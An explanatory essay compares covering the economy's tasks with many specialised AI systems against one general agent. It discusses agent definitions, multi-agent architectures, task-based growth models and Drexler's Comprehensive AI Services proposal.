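# Covering the whole range of economic tasks with many specialised AI systems instead of one general agent

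## What it means to automate an economy with specialised AI systems

Automating an economy means having machines do the work that people now do for pay. One way would be to build a general agent, a single AI system that can do nearly any job. Another would be to build many specialised AI systems, each for one bounded kind of work, with software passing the work from one to the next. Both approaches could in principle automate nearly all of that work, but they differ in what engineers have to build and maintain, and perhaps in how dangerous the result is.

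### One job, done two ways

To write a report on a company's finances, a general agent searches for the company's filings and recent news, extracts revenue and net income, writes and runs code to look for trends, and drafts the text. One model does all of this in one run, so it has the figures, the news and the calculations available when it starts drafting.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) splits much the same job among four agents. Agent A delegates the work, Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings, Agent C extracts the key figures from the filings, and Agent D runs code on those figures to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them can produce alone. The split also creates hand-offs, which the general agent largely avoids. If C reports revenue in thousands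 and D's code is written for millions, the analysis is wrong even though neither agent malfunctioned.

A task here is a piece of work with a result that someone can use or check separately, such as extracting net income from a filing. Most jobs are bundles of tasks. The task space is the set of all tasks that people do for pay, including tasks that do not yet exist. A collection of systems that handled every present occupation would therefore not cover new tasks as they appeared unless someone or something kept adding to it.

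A specialised system is an AI system built or tuned for one bounded kind of task, whatever its underlying model. A general model is a single trained model that can do many unrelated kinds of task, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A portfolio is a set of specialised systems that together cover many tasks, and its coverage is the share of the task space that at least one of those systems can do. Joining the systems requires an orchestration layer, which is the software, models or people that split up a job, assign the parts, pass information between systems and check the results. The orchestrator is the component of that layer that decides what happens next and which system does it, as Agent A does in the finance example.

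"Agent" is the least settled of these words. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which could include even a thermostat. A 2023 definition requires a system to keep contributing to its goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed that general intelligence could arrive as a growing set of separate AI services, suggested in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), that a system is an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. This section uses "agent" in a similar sense, to mean an AI system that chooses a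 series of actions to reach a goal. A general agent is a single agent that can pursue goals across most of the task space.

### Breadth, freedom to act and the replacement of labour

Discussions of advanced AI often conflate three properties: how many kinds of task a system can do, how much it does without supervision, and whether people still do the work themselves. These properties can easily vary independently.

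Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems on separate scales from 0 to 5, including one for autonomy, which corresponds to freedom to act, and one for generality, which corresponds to breadth.

| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 |

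A generality of 2 means mastery of a closely related set of tasks, and a 3 means success across several domains that call on different cognitive abilities. At autonomy level 2, a person has to stay engaged and be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system does everything itself in certain circumstances. The scores are the two authors' judgements, not measurements, and newer models have long since replaced both language models. Still, it is hard to dispute that the car has a much narrower range of skills than the chatbot and acts with much less supervision. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", another scheme for classifying AI systems, makes a similar separation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it as grading autonomy on a separate axis from depth of performance and breadth.

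Drexler gives a translation system as an example of an AI with broad knowledge but no freedom to act. It translates a chemistry book better if it has learned chemistry, and a novel better if it has learned a good deal about human motives, so there is reason to give it knowledge of almost everything. That knowledge may be superhuman, but the system is still a function that turns one string of text into another, with no plans and no way of acting on the world.

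A system's freedom to act also depends on what people connect it to, so two equally skilled systems can differ in how freely they act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. They also contrast a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices.

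A further distinction is whether a system assists labour or replaces it. A system is assistive if a person still does the task and uses the system to do it faster or better. It replaces labour if nobody does the task any more. Many products built on general models are assistive. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents into real use or pilots and surveyed the makers of 86 such systems. They found that even the agents facing outside customers typically supported human experts, who made the final check. A robotaxi, by contrast, is specialised and replaces the driver. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data firm Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The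 timing alone does not prove that Waymo is the cause, but one would expect a narrow system that does the whole task to compete with workers in this way.

Specialised AI systems can replace workers as well as assist them, though specialisation is often associated with assistance. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues against building general agents that could supplant people. It recommends "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that are narrow, passive, or otherwise under firm human control. The chapter predicts that AI agents will replace far fewer jobs wholesale if nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), but still considers "huge labor displacement" probable over a period of years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the hypothesis that more general agents could displace a wider part of the workforce. That seems right for any single system,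 but a thousand narrow systems that each take over one occupation's tasks would displace as many occupations as one general agent that took over all of them.

### Four arrangements

The finance example doesn't specify whether agents B, C and D are three separately trained models or three copies of one, and Tomašev and colleagues allow for both elsewhere in the paper. The difference is large enough that four arrangements need separate names.

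- (a) Narrow models joined by fixed software. One model can only extract figures from filings, another can only analyse a series of numbers, and a programmer has written the order of the steps in advance. An unusual request fails, or goes back to a person.
- (b) Narrow models directed by a general orchestrator. The same narrow models do the parts, but a general model interprets the request, chooses which of them to call and assembles the report.
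- (c) Copies of one general model given specialised roles. The searcher, the extractor, the analyst and the writer are all the same model with different instructions and tools.
- (d) One general agent. A single model does the whole job itself.

The three arrangements differ in who or what has broad ability. In (a), only the programmers who designed the pipeline have it. In (b), one component has it, and in (c), every component does, whatever its assigned role. A role in (c) is narrow only because of its instructions and tools, so changing those can turn an extractor into a lawyer or a travel agent, which isn't possible with a narrow model.

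Real products often blend the types. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed automates the paperwork for medical insurance approvals. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but cannot change the order. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows like this one. These workflows have a fixed order, as in arrangement (a), but mostly use general models within the steps. Three other teams paired specialised chemistry models with general reasoning models, which is closer to (b).

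### Why most multi-agent products do not test narrow systems

Products sold as teams of specialised agents might look like early evidence that a portfolio of narrow systems works. Mostly they are arrangement (c).

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes each agent as a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*), where *b* is the underlying language model, *p* is the prompt that sets the agent's role, and *τ* is the set of tools it can use. A system is homogeneous if every agent has the same *b* and heterogeneous otherwise. The paper finds that most current multi-agent systems are homogeneous.

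The paper then shows that a single agent can stand in for a homogeneous team. The agent keeps one conversation going, and at each step the model receives the prompt of whichever role comes next, together with the history so far. The model therefore gets the same inputs in the same order as it would in the team, so any given transcript has the same probability in both cases. The proof assumes that tools return the same result for the same input, that the choice of next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, and that text generation is either deterministic or uses the same random draws in both cases. It also assumes that all roles share one history, which isn't true when designers deliberately keep roles apart, for example so that a checker can judge the work without seeing the earlier conversation. In experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping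 and travel planning, mostly with the small and now old model GPT-4o-mini, one agent performed about as well as the homogeneous teams. It also cost less, because a single conversation can reuse computation on text that separate copies would each have to process again.

In a pilot in the same paper, a single model matched an automatically designed team that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent research, however, finds that heterogeneous roles consistently improve performance. Neither result settles much about narrow models, because both models in the pilot are general ones and the survey counts a team as heterogeneous if its agents run on different models or just have distinct functional specialisations.

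Products on the market provide partial evidence for the same conclusion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on one of three families of general model: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This is good evidence about what popular agents run on. But the index includes only agents that can do general-purpose work, so it excludes those confined to one field, such as law, and doesn't show how many narrow systems are in use.

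Pan and colleagues applied no such filter. Fourteen of their 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. Five fine-tuned models on examples from their own field, at least for some clients, and four of those five combined the result with an off-the-shelf model. The survey has data on the number of models for only 22 systems, and 59% of those used more than one. In interviews, teams often gave mundane reasons for using several models, such as sending easy subtasks to a cheaper one. One team kept an old model running because the upgrade would have broken its workflow. The chemistry models and the text-to-speech models in two voice products are narrow in the relevant sense, but each works alongside a general model.

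This is why the success of arrangement (c) does not show that (a) can work. Suppose a filing arrives in an odd format, or last year's revenue is missing because the company changed its accounting year. A general model in the extractor's role has a fair chance of noticing the problem and working around it, because it has far more ability than the role requires. A narrow extractor can do only what its makers trained it to do, and the fixed software around it can handle only the cases a programmer foresaw. Testing (a) would require removing the general model's spare ability. Likewise, a single agent that matches a team of its own copies may not match a team of narrow models, because a narrow model may do something that the general one cannot.

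### The position in late 2026

Specialised systems already do some large jobs on their own. Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, but nearly half the miles it drives there are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Weather services also use specialised models to forecast storms.

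Much office and software work has gone to general models instead. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields of use that Pan and colleagues recorded, well ahead of many smaller ones. People still did much of the orchestrating, since 68% of the agents in the survey ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Those figures date from April to November 2025, and the limits have probably loosened since. Even the robotaxi has people in its orchestration layer, since the car may call on remote staff when it cannot resolve a situation.

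Nobody has yet shown that a portfolio could expand from here to cover nearly the whole task space. Besides succeeding at separate tasks, the systems would have to work together at a bearable cost, and something would have to handle the tasks nobody planned for. If a general orchestrator does this, as in arrangement (b), the portfolio may include the very kind of general agent it was meant to replace.

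People disagree about whether a portfolio of specialised systems would be safer. *Keep the Future Human* favours composite systems partly because no component would come close to AGI. Only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable, and people could monitor how the parts work together. Tomašev and colleagues worry about much the same arrangement because general capability could emerge from a network of limited agents, possibly without anyone immediately recognising it.

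## How many tasks must be automated before growth changes

A set of specialised AI systems that covered 95% of tasks would leave people doing the other 5%. Whether those remaining tasks hold back the whole economy depends on how well extra output from the automated tasks can substitute for output from the rest. Forecasts of growth in 2040 range from slightly above the long-run American average of 2% a year to more than 30%. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about the last tasks and how soon machines will be able to do them.

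### Every task as a weak link

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks that all feed into total output. Leaving out the time subscripts, their production function is

Y = Z × ( ∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and Z is other influences on productivity, such as better products. The integral adds up the terms for all the tasks. The output of each task is Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ, where Kᵢ is the capital working on the task (which includes AI), Lᵢ is the labour, and aᵢ and bᵢ are their productivities. Machines can therefore replace workers completely within a single task, and firms automate the task once the machine is cheaper.

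σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0.2 they hardly switch, much as a company with no delivery drivers gains little from cheaper bookkeeping.

Any σ below 1 makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative. At σ = 0.2 it is −4, so each task enters the sum as 1/Yᵢ⁴. Scarce tasks dominate the sum, and a task with unlimited output adds nothing to it. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. Doubling one task's output raises the total by 17%, and making it unlimited raises the total by only 19%. Halving it cuts the total by 41%.

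Economists call a task a weak link if total output stays finite even when the output of every other task is unlimited. Every task is a weak link when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. When σ is 1 or higher, unlimited output of a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited.

### Automating 95% or 99% of tasks

Suppose that all tasks carry equal weight, people do all of them, and the same number of people work on each. Machines then start producing unlimited amounts of a share β of the tasks. The terms for those tasks fall to zero, so only a fraction 1−β of the original sum remains. If the number of people on each remaining task stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

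(1−β)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ = 0.2, the exponent is −1/4. Even with unlimited production of the automated tasks, automating 95% of tasks therefore multiplies output by only the fourth root of 20, or about 2.1, and automating 99% multiplies it by only the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2.

The workers whose tasks the machines took over might instead move to the tasks that remain. Each of those tasks then has 1/(1−β) times as many people on it, and the factor becomes

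(1−β)^(1/(σ−1))

Output now rises about 42-fold at 95% automation and 316-fold at 99%. The machines are the same as before, so the extra factor of 20 at 95%, or 100 at 99%, comes entirely from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. A portfolio with gaps could therefore be very valuable if the people it displaces can do the tasks it can't. It would be worth much less if those tasks needed years of training or a rare talent, or if displaced workers stopped working.

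Both factors are one-time increases in the level of output, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long the increase takes. Spread over 30 years, a factor of 2.1 adds about 2.5% a year and a factor of 42 adds about 13%. Afterwards, if nobody ever automates the remaining tasks, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose partly by introspection.

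Their own examples keep labour where it is and weigh tasks by their share of GDP instead of counting them. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, at a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar result from a later article by Jones, in which cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same figure at σ = 0.2.

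Weighting tasks by cost also matters for a portfolio of specialised systems, which could cover 90% of tasks by count but only half of the economy's spending on labour.

### What past automation suggests

All of this depends on σ being well below 1, and the evidence for that is decent but indirect. Nobody has measured substitution between tasks across a whole economy, but economists have often measured substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates that mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds on σ, because firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

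Computers provide a second piece of evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income spent on computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much past growth came from automating new tasks. They had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Most of those tasks left the task space long ago, when people stopped doing them for pay, so this share doesn't measure coverage as defined here. But it shows that machines can take over about half of an economy's tasks within a lifetime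 without a lasting increase in the growth rate.

The two economists then calculate what would have happened if no new tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same speed. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. At least 87% of it would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the same third of tasks, making those tasks very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then have applied to a negligible part of the economy.

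If this is right, adding tasks to a portfolio matters far more in the long run than perfecting the systems already in it. However, the number is sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes σ = 0.3, and the minimum loss falls to 57% at σ = 0.1. Halving Deep Research's estimate of the pace of automation has a larger effect, cutting machines' minimum lead over people in yearly productivity growth from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The result depends heavily on a chatbot's reading of industrial history, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement".

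### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model for their forecasts. Automation raises output, some of it funds research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model at two speeds.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth then keeps accelerating until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite incomes, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful.

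The growth explosion happens only if machines take over the last weak links. When Jones and Tonetti assume that 3% of tasks will always need people, growth rises for a while and then falls towards 0.5% a year. They suggest that people might keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In the slower simulation, whether machines ever take over the last 3% makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

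The model also gives a rough threshold, and it concerns the pace of automation more than the share of tasks already automated. Suppose the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever quite reaching it. The strength of the feedback loop is then approximately

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + x/(1−σ)) / growth in output

where x is the percentage of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. With σ = 0.3, people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, Φ reaches 1 when x is about 1.75%. The estimate for American business is 1.7%, almost exactly at the threshold, while the computer industry's 4% gives a Φ of about 2. Even then the explosion takes some 40 years, because the remaining tasks hold output back until very few of them are left.

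These forecasts are still changing. A January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti put incomes in 2060 at 19% above trend, but the March version lowered that to 13%. A further version followed in May. Jones's slides from that month, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give growth of 2.6%, compared with 2.5% in the March version, and raise the fast scenario's growth in 2040 from 9.6% to 13%. The slow scenario has barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but the large revision to the fast one suggests that its exact dates are unreliable. Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its harms.

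### A model in which partial automation is enough

The research group Epoch AI reaches a very different answer with a model that has much the same structure. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), models a planner who divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. More computing power allows larger training runs, which produce AI that can do a larger share of tasks. Computing power not used for training runs "digital workers" that do those tasks, and the output they add pays for more chips.

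Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in this model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. They then add three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the quickest East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century.

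Part of the explanation is that GATE uses a different σ. It also treats tasks as complements, but its default setting implies σ ≈ 0.606. Putting that value into the two formulas from the worked example shows how much the results depend on σ. The table gives the factor by which output rises when machines do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.2, workers stay put | σ = 0.2, workers move | σ = 0.606, workers stay put | σ = 0.606, workers move |
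|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 42 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 316 | 1,200 | 119,000 |

No economy could reach the largest of these numbers, since land, energy and materials would run short first. The top row is more informative because GATE lets workers move freely by default. A 2.5-fold gain amounts to growth of about 20% a year over five years, but only 3% a year over 30. The match with GATE's 20% is partly coincidence, since GATE also combines tasks with capital and land. But the calculation shows how two models in which gaps limit output can still produce different growth rates. GATE's planner invests so heavily that most of the gain arrives within a few years, whereas Jones and Tonetti's economy automates at a pace taken from history.

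GATE's timeline is hard to believe. Potlogea and Ho themselves call its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a commitment of $500 billion counted as enormous. In addition, GATE does not separately model the robots that manual tasks would need. It seems reasonable to keep the qualitative finding that fast partial automation can produce a surge in growth, and to discard the dates.

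*Explosive Growth from AI*, an earlier review by Epoch AI, similarly holds that growth could surge briefly even if some work still needs people, particularly if automation takes less than ten years. It also accepts that leaving 25% of tasks to people could plausibly prevent explosive growth if tasks depend strongly on one another.

GATE describes one increasingly general AI model rather than a portfolio of specialised ones. It ranks all tasks by difficulty, and each larger training run lets AI do harder tasks. The most advanced models do all the automated work. It leaves out the separate effort of building a system for each kind of task.

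### Does the slow forecast assume that AI stays narrow?

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about how general AI systems will be. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on a century in which each machine did a limited set of tasks, so engineers had to tackle each remaining task more or less afresh. A system whose learning carries over from one task to the next could automate many of them at once. The post expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and σ between human tasks would no longer matter.

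Jones and Tonetti don't assume that AI is narrow. Their equations don't refer to generality, and in their fast scenario machines throughout the economy improve at the computer industry's pace. But the criticism of their calibration is fair, because data that end in 2023 or earlier can't show much about recent AI. The post is weakest on physical work. AI has quickly matched or beaten people on many cognitive tasks, but the post gives little support for extending that trend to robots.

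This objection is a reason to expect slower growth from a portfolio of specialised systems than from general ones. If removing the last weak links quickly requires generality, the historical record of one machine per task would be a fair guide to the portfolio's effect on growth. The portfolio would bring faster growth than that record suggests only if people or AI could produce new specialised systems much faster than engineers have produced new machines.

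Firms would at least have a strong incentive to try. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in Jones and Tonetti's model improves machines across all tasks at once. In reality, firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, because they can charge a lot for relieving one. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment, and AI self-improvement to the model. Each change would probably speed up growth, but Coey has not built the extended model, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even at a high price, a specialised system for a rare task might not pay for itself.

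Some gaps in automation may not matter for growth. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, but the economist Pascual Restrepo separates the tasks that growth requires from supplementary ones, according to Fortune (2026). In Restrepo's model, once AI does all the essential tasks, adding computing power is enough to expand the economy, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero even though some people still work. Bayesian Investor similarly suggests that people might keep doing dementia care and professional sport without slowing the expansion of industry.

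This would make a portfolio's job much easier, but it may help less than it seems to. As manufactured goods and software become cheap, people tend to spend more of their income on whatever is still scarce. Care work could then substantially slow measured GDP growth even if no factory or laboratory depended on it. It matters less for forecasting how fast industry or science can expand than for forecasting GDP.

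### Tools, agents and the missing case

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI consists of narrow systems that make people more productive but never fully replace them. In "Agent World", AI can do any work at least as well as people can, without supervision, and can copy itself. The names suggest a comparison between specialised systems and general agents.

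In Sytsma's growth model, researchers produce new ideas, which raise productivity. AI contributes to producing both ideas and goods and services. In Tool World, AI raises the output of each human worker and researcher. In Agent World, computing power supplies additional workers and researchers, so their number can grow much faster than the human population. Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 2025 to 2045, running the model many times with different parameter values to see how much the result depends on them.

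Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its GDP was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, although the report elsewhere gives the ratio as three and as nearly four. A steady gap of 3.8 points would compound to a ratio of only about 2.1 over 20 years. The reported ratio is higher largely because of a minority of extreme runs, including some in which Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power to run them.

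The runs also show a kind of weak-link effect in research. In runs where AI agents made up 90% or more of the research workforce, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045, while replacing a smaller share of researchers brought much smaller gains.

These figures are weak evidence about specialised systems as such. Sytsma describes Tool World as "bottlenecked by the human population growth rate", a limit built into the scenario's definition. Tool World grows slowly because every task still needs a person, and would even if its tools were extremely broad. The 3.8 points therefore estimate what an economy gives up by keeping AI assistive, not by keeping each system narrow. The estimate assumes, as Sytsma states, that autonomous AI turns out to be safe.

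Neither Tool World nor Agent World includes narrow systems that replace workers, such as robotaxis. Jones's slides contrast ride-hailing drivers, whose wages fall when AI does the whole job, with radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen because reading scans is only part of their work. An economy with thousands of systems like the robotaxi, some of them in research, could grow without a growing population. It could resemble Agent World if those systems covered nearly all tasks, or Tool World if they left important gaps.

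Jones and Tonetti's production function can represent a portfolio of specialised systems, because capital can do a task alone in it, whether or not the same machine can also do other tasks. A portfolio and a general agent that were equally productive at every task would give the same output with the same capital and labour. Any economic difference between them would have to come from how many tasks each can do and what it costs to build the systems and make them work together.

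## Drexler's proposal to cover the range of tasks with separate AI services

A portfolio of specialised systems could change growth quickly only if something kept building systems for the tasks the portfolio did not yet cover. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposed that AI systems could do this building too. He called the idea Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

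### Services, and the service of making services

Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, defines a service as an AI system that does a task within limits on its results, resources and time. Drexler's broadly knowledgeable translation system qualifies because each job ends when the translation is finished. An agent can also be a service if its task has an end.

CAIS is meant to be comprehensive because making a new service is itself a task that other services can do. When a request arrives that no existing service can handle, a service-making service trains a new system or combines old ones. Together the services could then do any task, though some only after a delay. Drexler is willing to call the whole collection generally intelligent, and disputes only that general intelligence must take the form of a single agent. He expects AI not only to assist people but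 to take over their tasks one at a time, potentially until none are left.

### Why Drexler expected specialisation

Drexler starts from organisations such as firms, which can do things that no single person can because their members have different knowledge and do different jobs. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so different people can learn them at the same time. Drexler expects that developers can likewise train separate AI systems in parallel where bodies of knowledge are only loosely connected.

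Day-to-day work has similar divisions. Someone has to coordinate the chemists, engineers and accountants who run a chemical plant, but that person needs only a little of each specialist's knowledge. Drexler argues that putting all this work into one opaque system would reproduce the divisions inside it, where people could no longer see them.

The comparison with firms is limited, since people specialise largely because they lack the time to learn four professions. Drexler accepts that slow human learning forces people to specialise, but replies that merging the four fields would bring little benefit even without that constraint. Even a small benefit counts in favour of merging them, so if one model can learn all four fields, whether to split them depends on cost.

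Drexler's most technical example is a 2017 translation system built as a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component that picks a few of them for each piece of input. The developers assigned no roles to the thousands of experts, but during training the experts came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. The design can make a model 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation, so division of labour can be efficient even within what looks like a single task. The example is much weaker evidence for separate services, because the developers trained all the experts together as one network and no expert could translate a sentence alone.

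*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) favours combining specialist models for reasons that have more to do with maintenance. A narrow system is easier to test because its range of inputs is smaller and the right answers are usually clearer. Experts in its field can contribute more directly. Developers can also improve one specialist without disturbing the others, whereas fixing a general model in one area often makes it worse in another.

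### Matching a request to a service

Thousands of services are of little use without a way to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggests giving every task and service a position in one mathematical space and sending each request to a service near its task.

The positions are embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents something such as an image, a sentence or a molecule. Neural networks learn embeddings with tens to thousands of numbers, in which similar things get similar vectors. A common measure of how similar two vectors *q* and *k* are is their cosine similarity:

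cos(q, k) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ) / (|q| × |k|)

Here |q| is the length of *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0, so a much higher score is informative.

The numbers in a task's embedding might reflect the type of work, the subject, the kind of output and how quickly someone needs it. Developers would train the embeddings of tasks and services jointly, so that each service ends up near the tasks that suit it.

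Suppose the space has only three dimensions, for language, vision and medicine. (Real embeddings have many more, and single dimensions rarely have such clear meanings.) The portfolio consists of a translator, a system that identifies plants from photographs, and an X-ray reader. Suppose a service can handle any request that scores at least 0.8 with it. One request is to translate a gym's safety notice, and another is to translate a hospital discharge letter full of clinical shorthand. All the vectors have length 1, so the score equals the numerator of the formula.

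| Service | Vector | Safety notice (0.96, 0, 0.28) | Discharge letter (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Plant identifier | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| X-ray reader | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.22 | 0.64 |

The safety notice goes to the translator. The discharge letter falls in a gap, because no service scores 0.8.

Drexler describes services as tiles that cover regions of the space, with gaps where nobody has built a service yet. A broader service is a larger tile. If the translator had also learned medicine, it might handle everything that scores above 0.5, and the discharge letter would fall inside its tile.

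The search is easy. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. The retailer Alibaba used this method for product recommendations on a scale of billions. Developers could also do some of the matching in advance by permanently connecting a service to a source of similar tasks.

When a request does fall in a gap, the proposal offers three increasingly expensive ways to fill it:

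1. Adapt an existing service. The system finds services close to the request and fine-tunes one, which means training it further on examples of the new task.
2. Train a new service. Metalearning systems, which use experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones efficiently, produce a service on demand. Drexler pictures such a system as a large but slow tile, because the first request has to pay for the data and computing power.
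3. Do AI research. If the available training methods don't work, research services look for new model designs, training algorithms and data.

Once a new service exists, any other system in the portfolio can use it for similar tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, the speed of these steps would help determine *x*, the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

### AI research without a self-improving agent

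Drexler argues that the last of the three steps doesn't require a powerful AI to rewrite itself. As Shah describes the process, researchers develop a new service by choosing a problem, defining a range of possible solutions, writing down an objective and running an optimisation method. Each of these is itself a task, so services can gradually take them over. One might propose model designs while another prepares data and a third runs tests. Better components then lead to better research services, which produce better components in turn, so the technology as a whole improves itself.

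Developers can also separate learning from doing. They can switch off learning once a system is good enough, so a translation system can keep translating without changing. The blogger Peter McCluskey, quoted in Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), compares this with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler replaced machines that copy themselves with factories that make machines.

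In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler points to steps of this kind that have already happened. Researchers used to work out by hand the derivatives for training each new family of neural networks, until software automated the job. Better methods of choosing training settings often need about a tenth of the computation required to try every combination. In his account, people still connect most of the tools, and progress comes from many small improvements.

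Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a different end point, in which one AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company had not reached that point, but it was already delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. Since Anthropic's main products are general models, general models presumably do much of this work too. If so, current practice supports Drexler's claim that AI can speed up AI research before any system fully redesigns itself, but gives less support to the idea that narrow tools will do most of the work.

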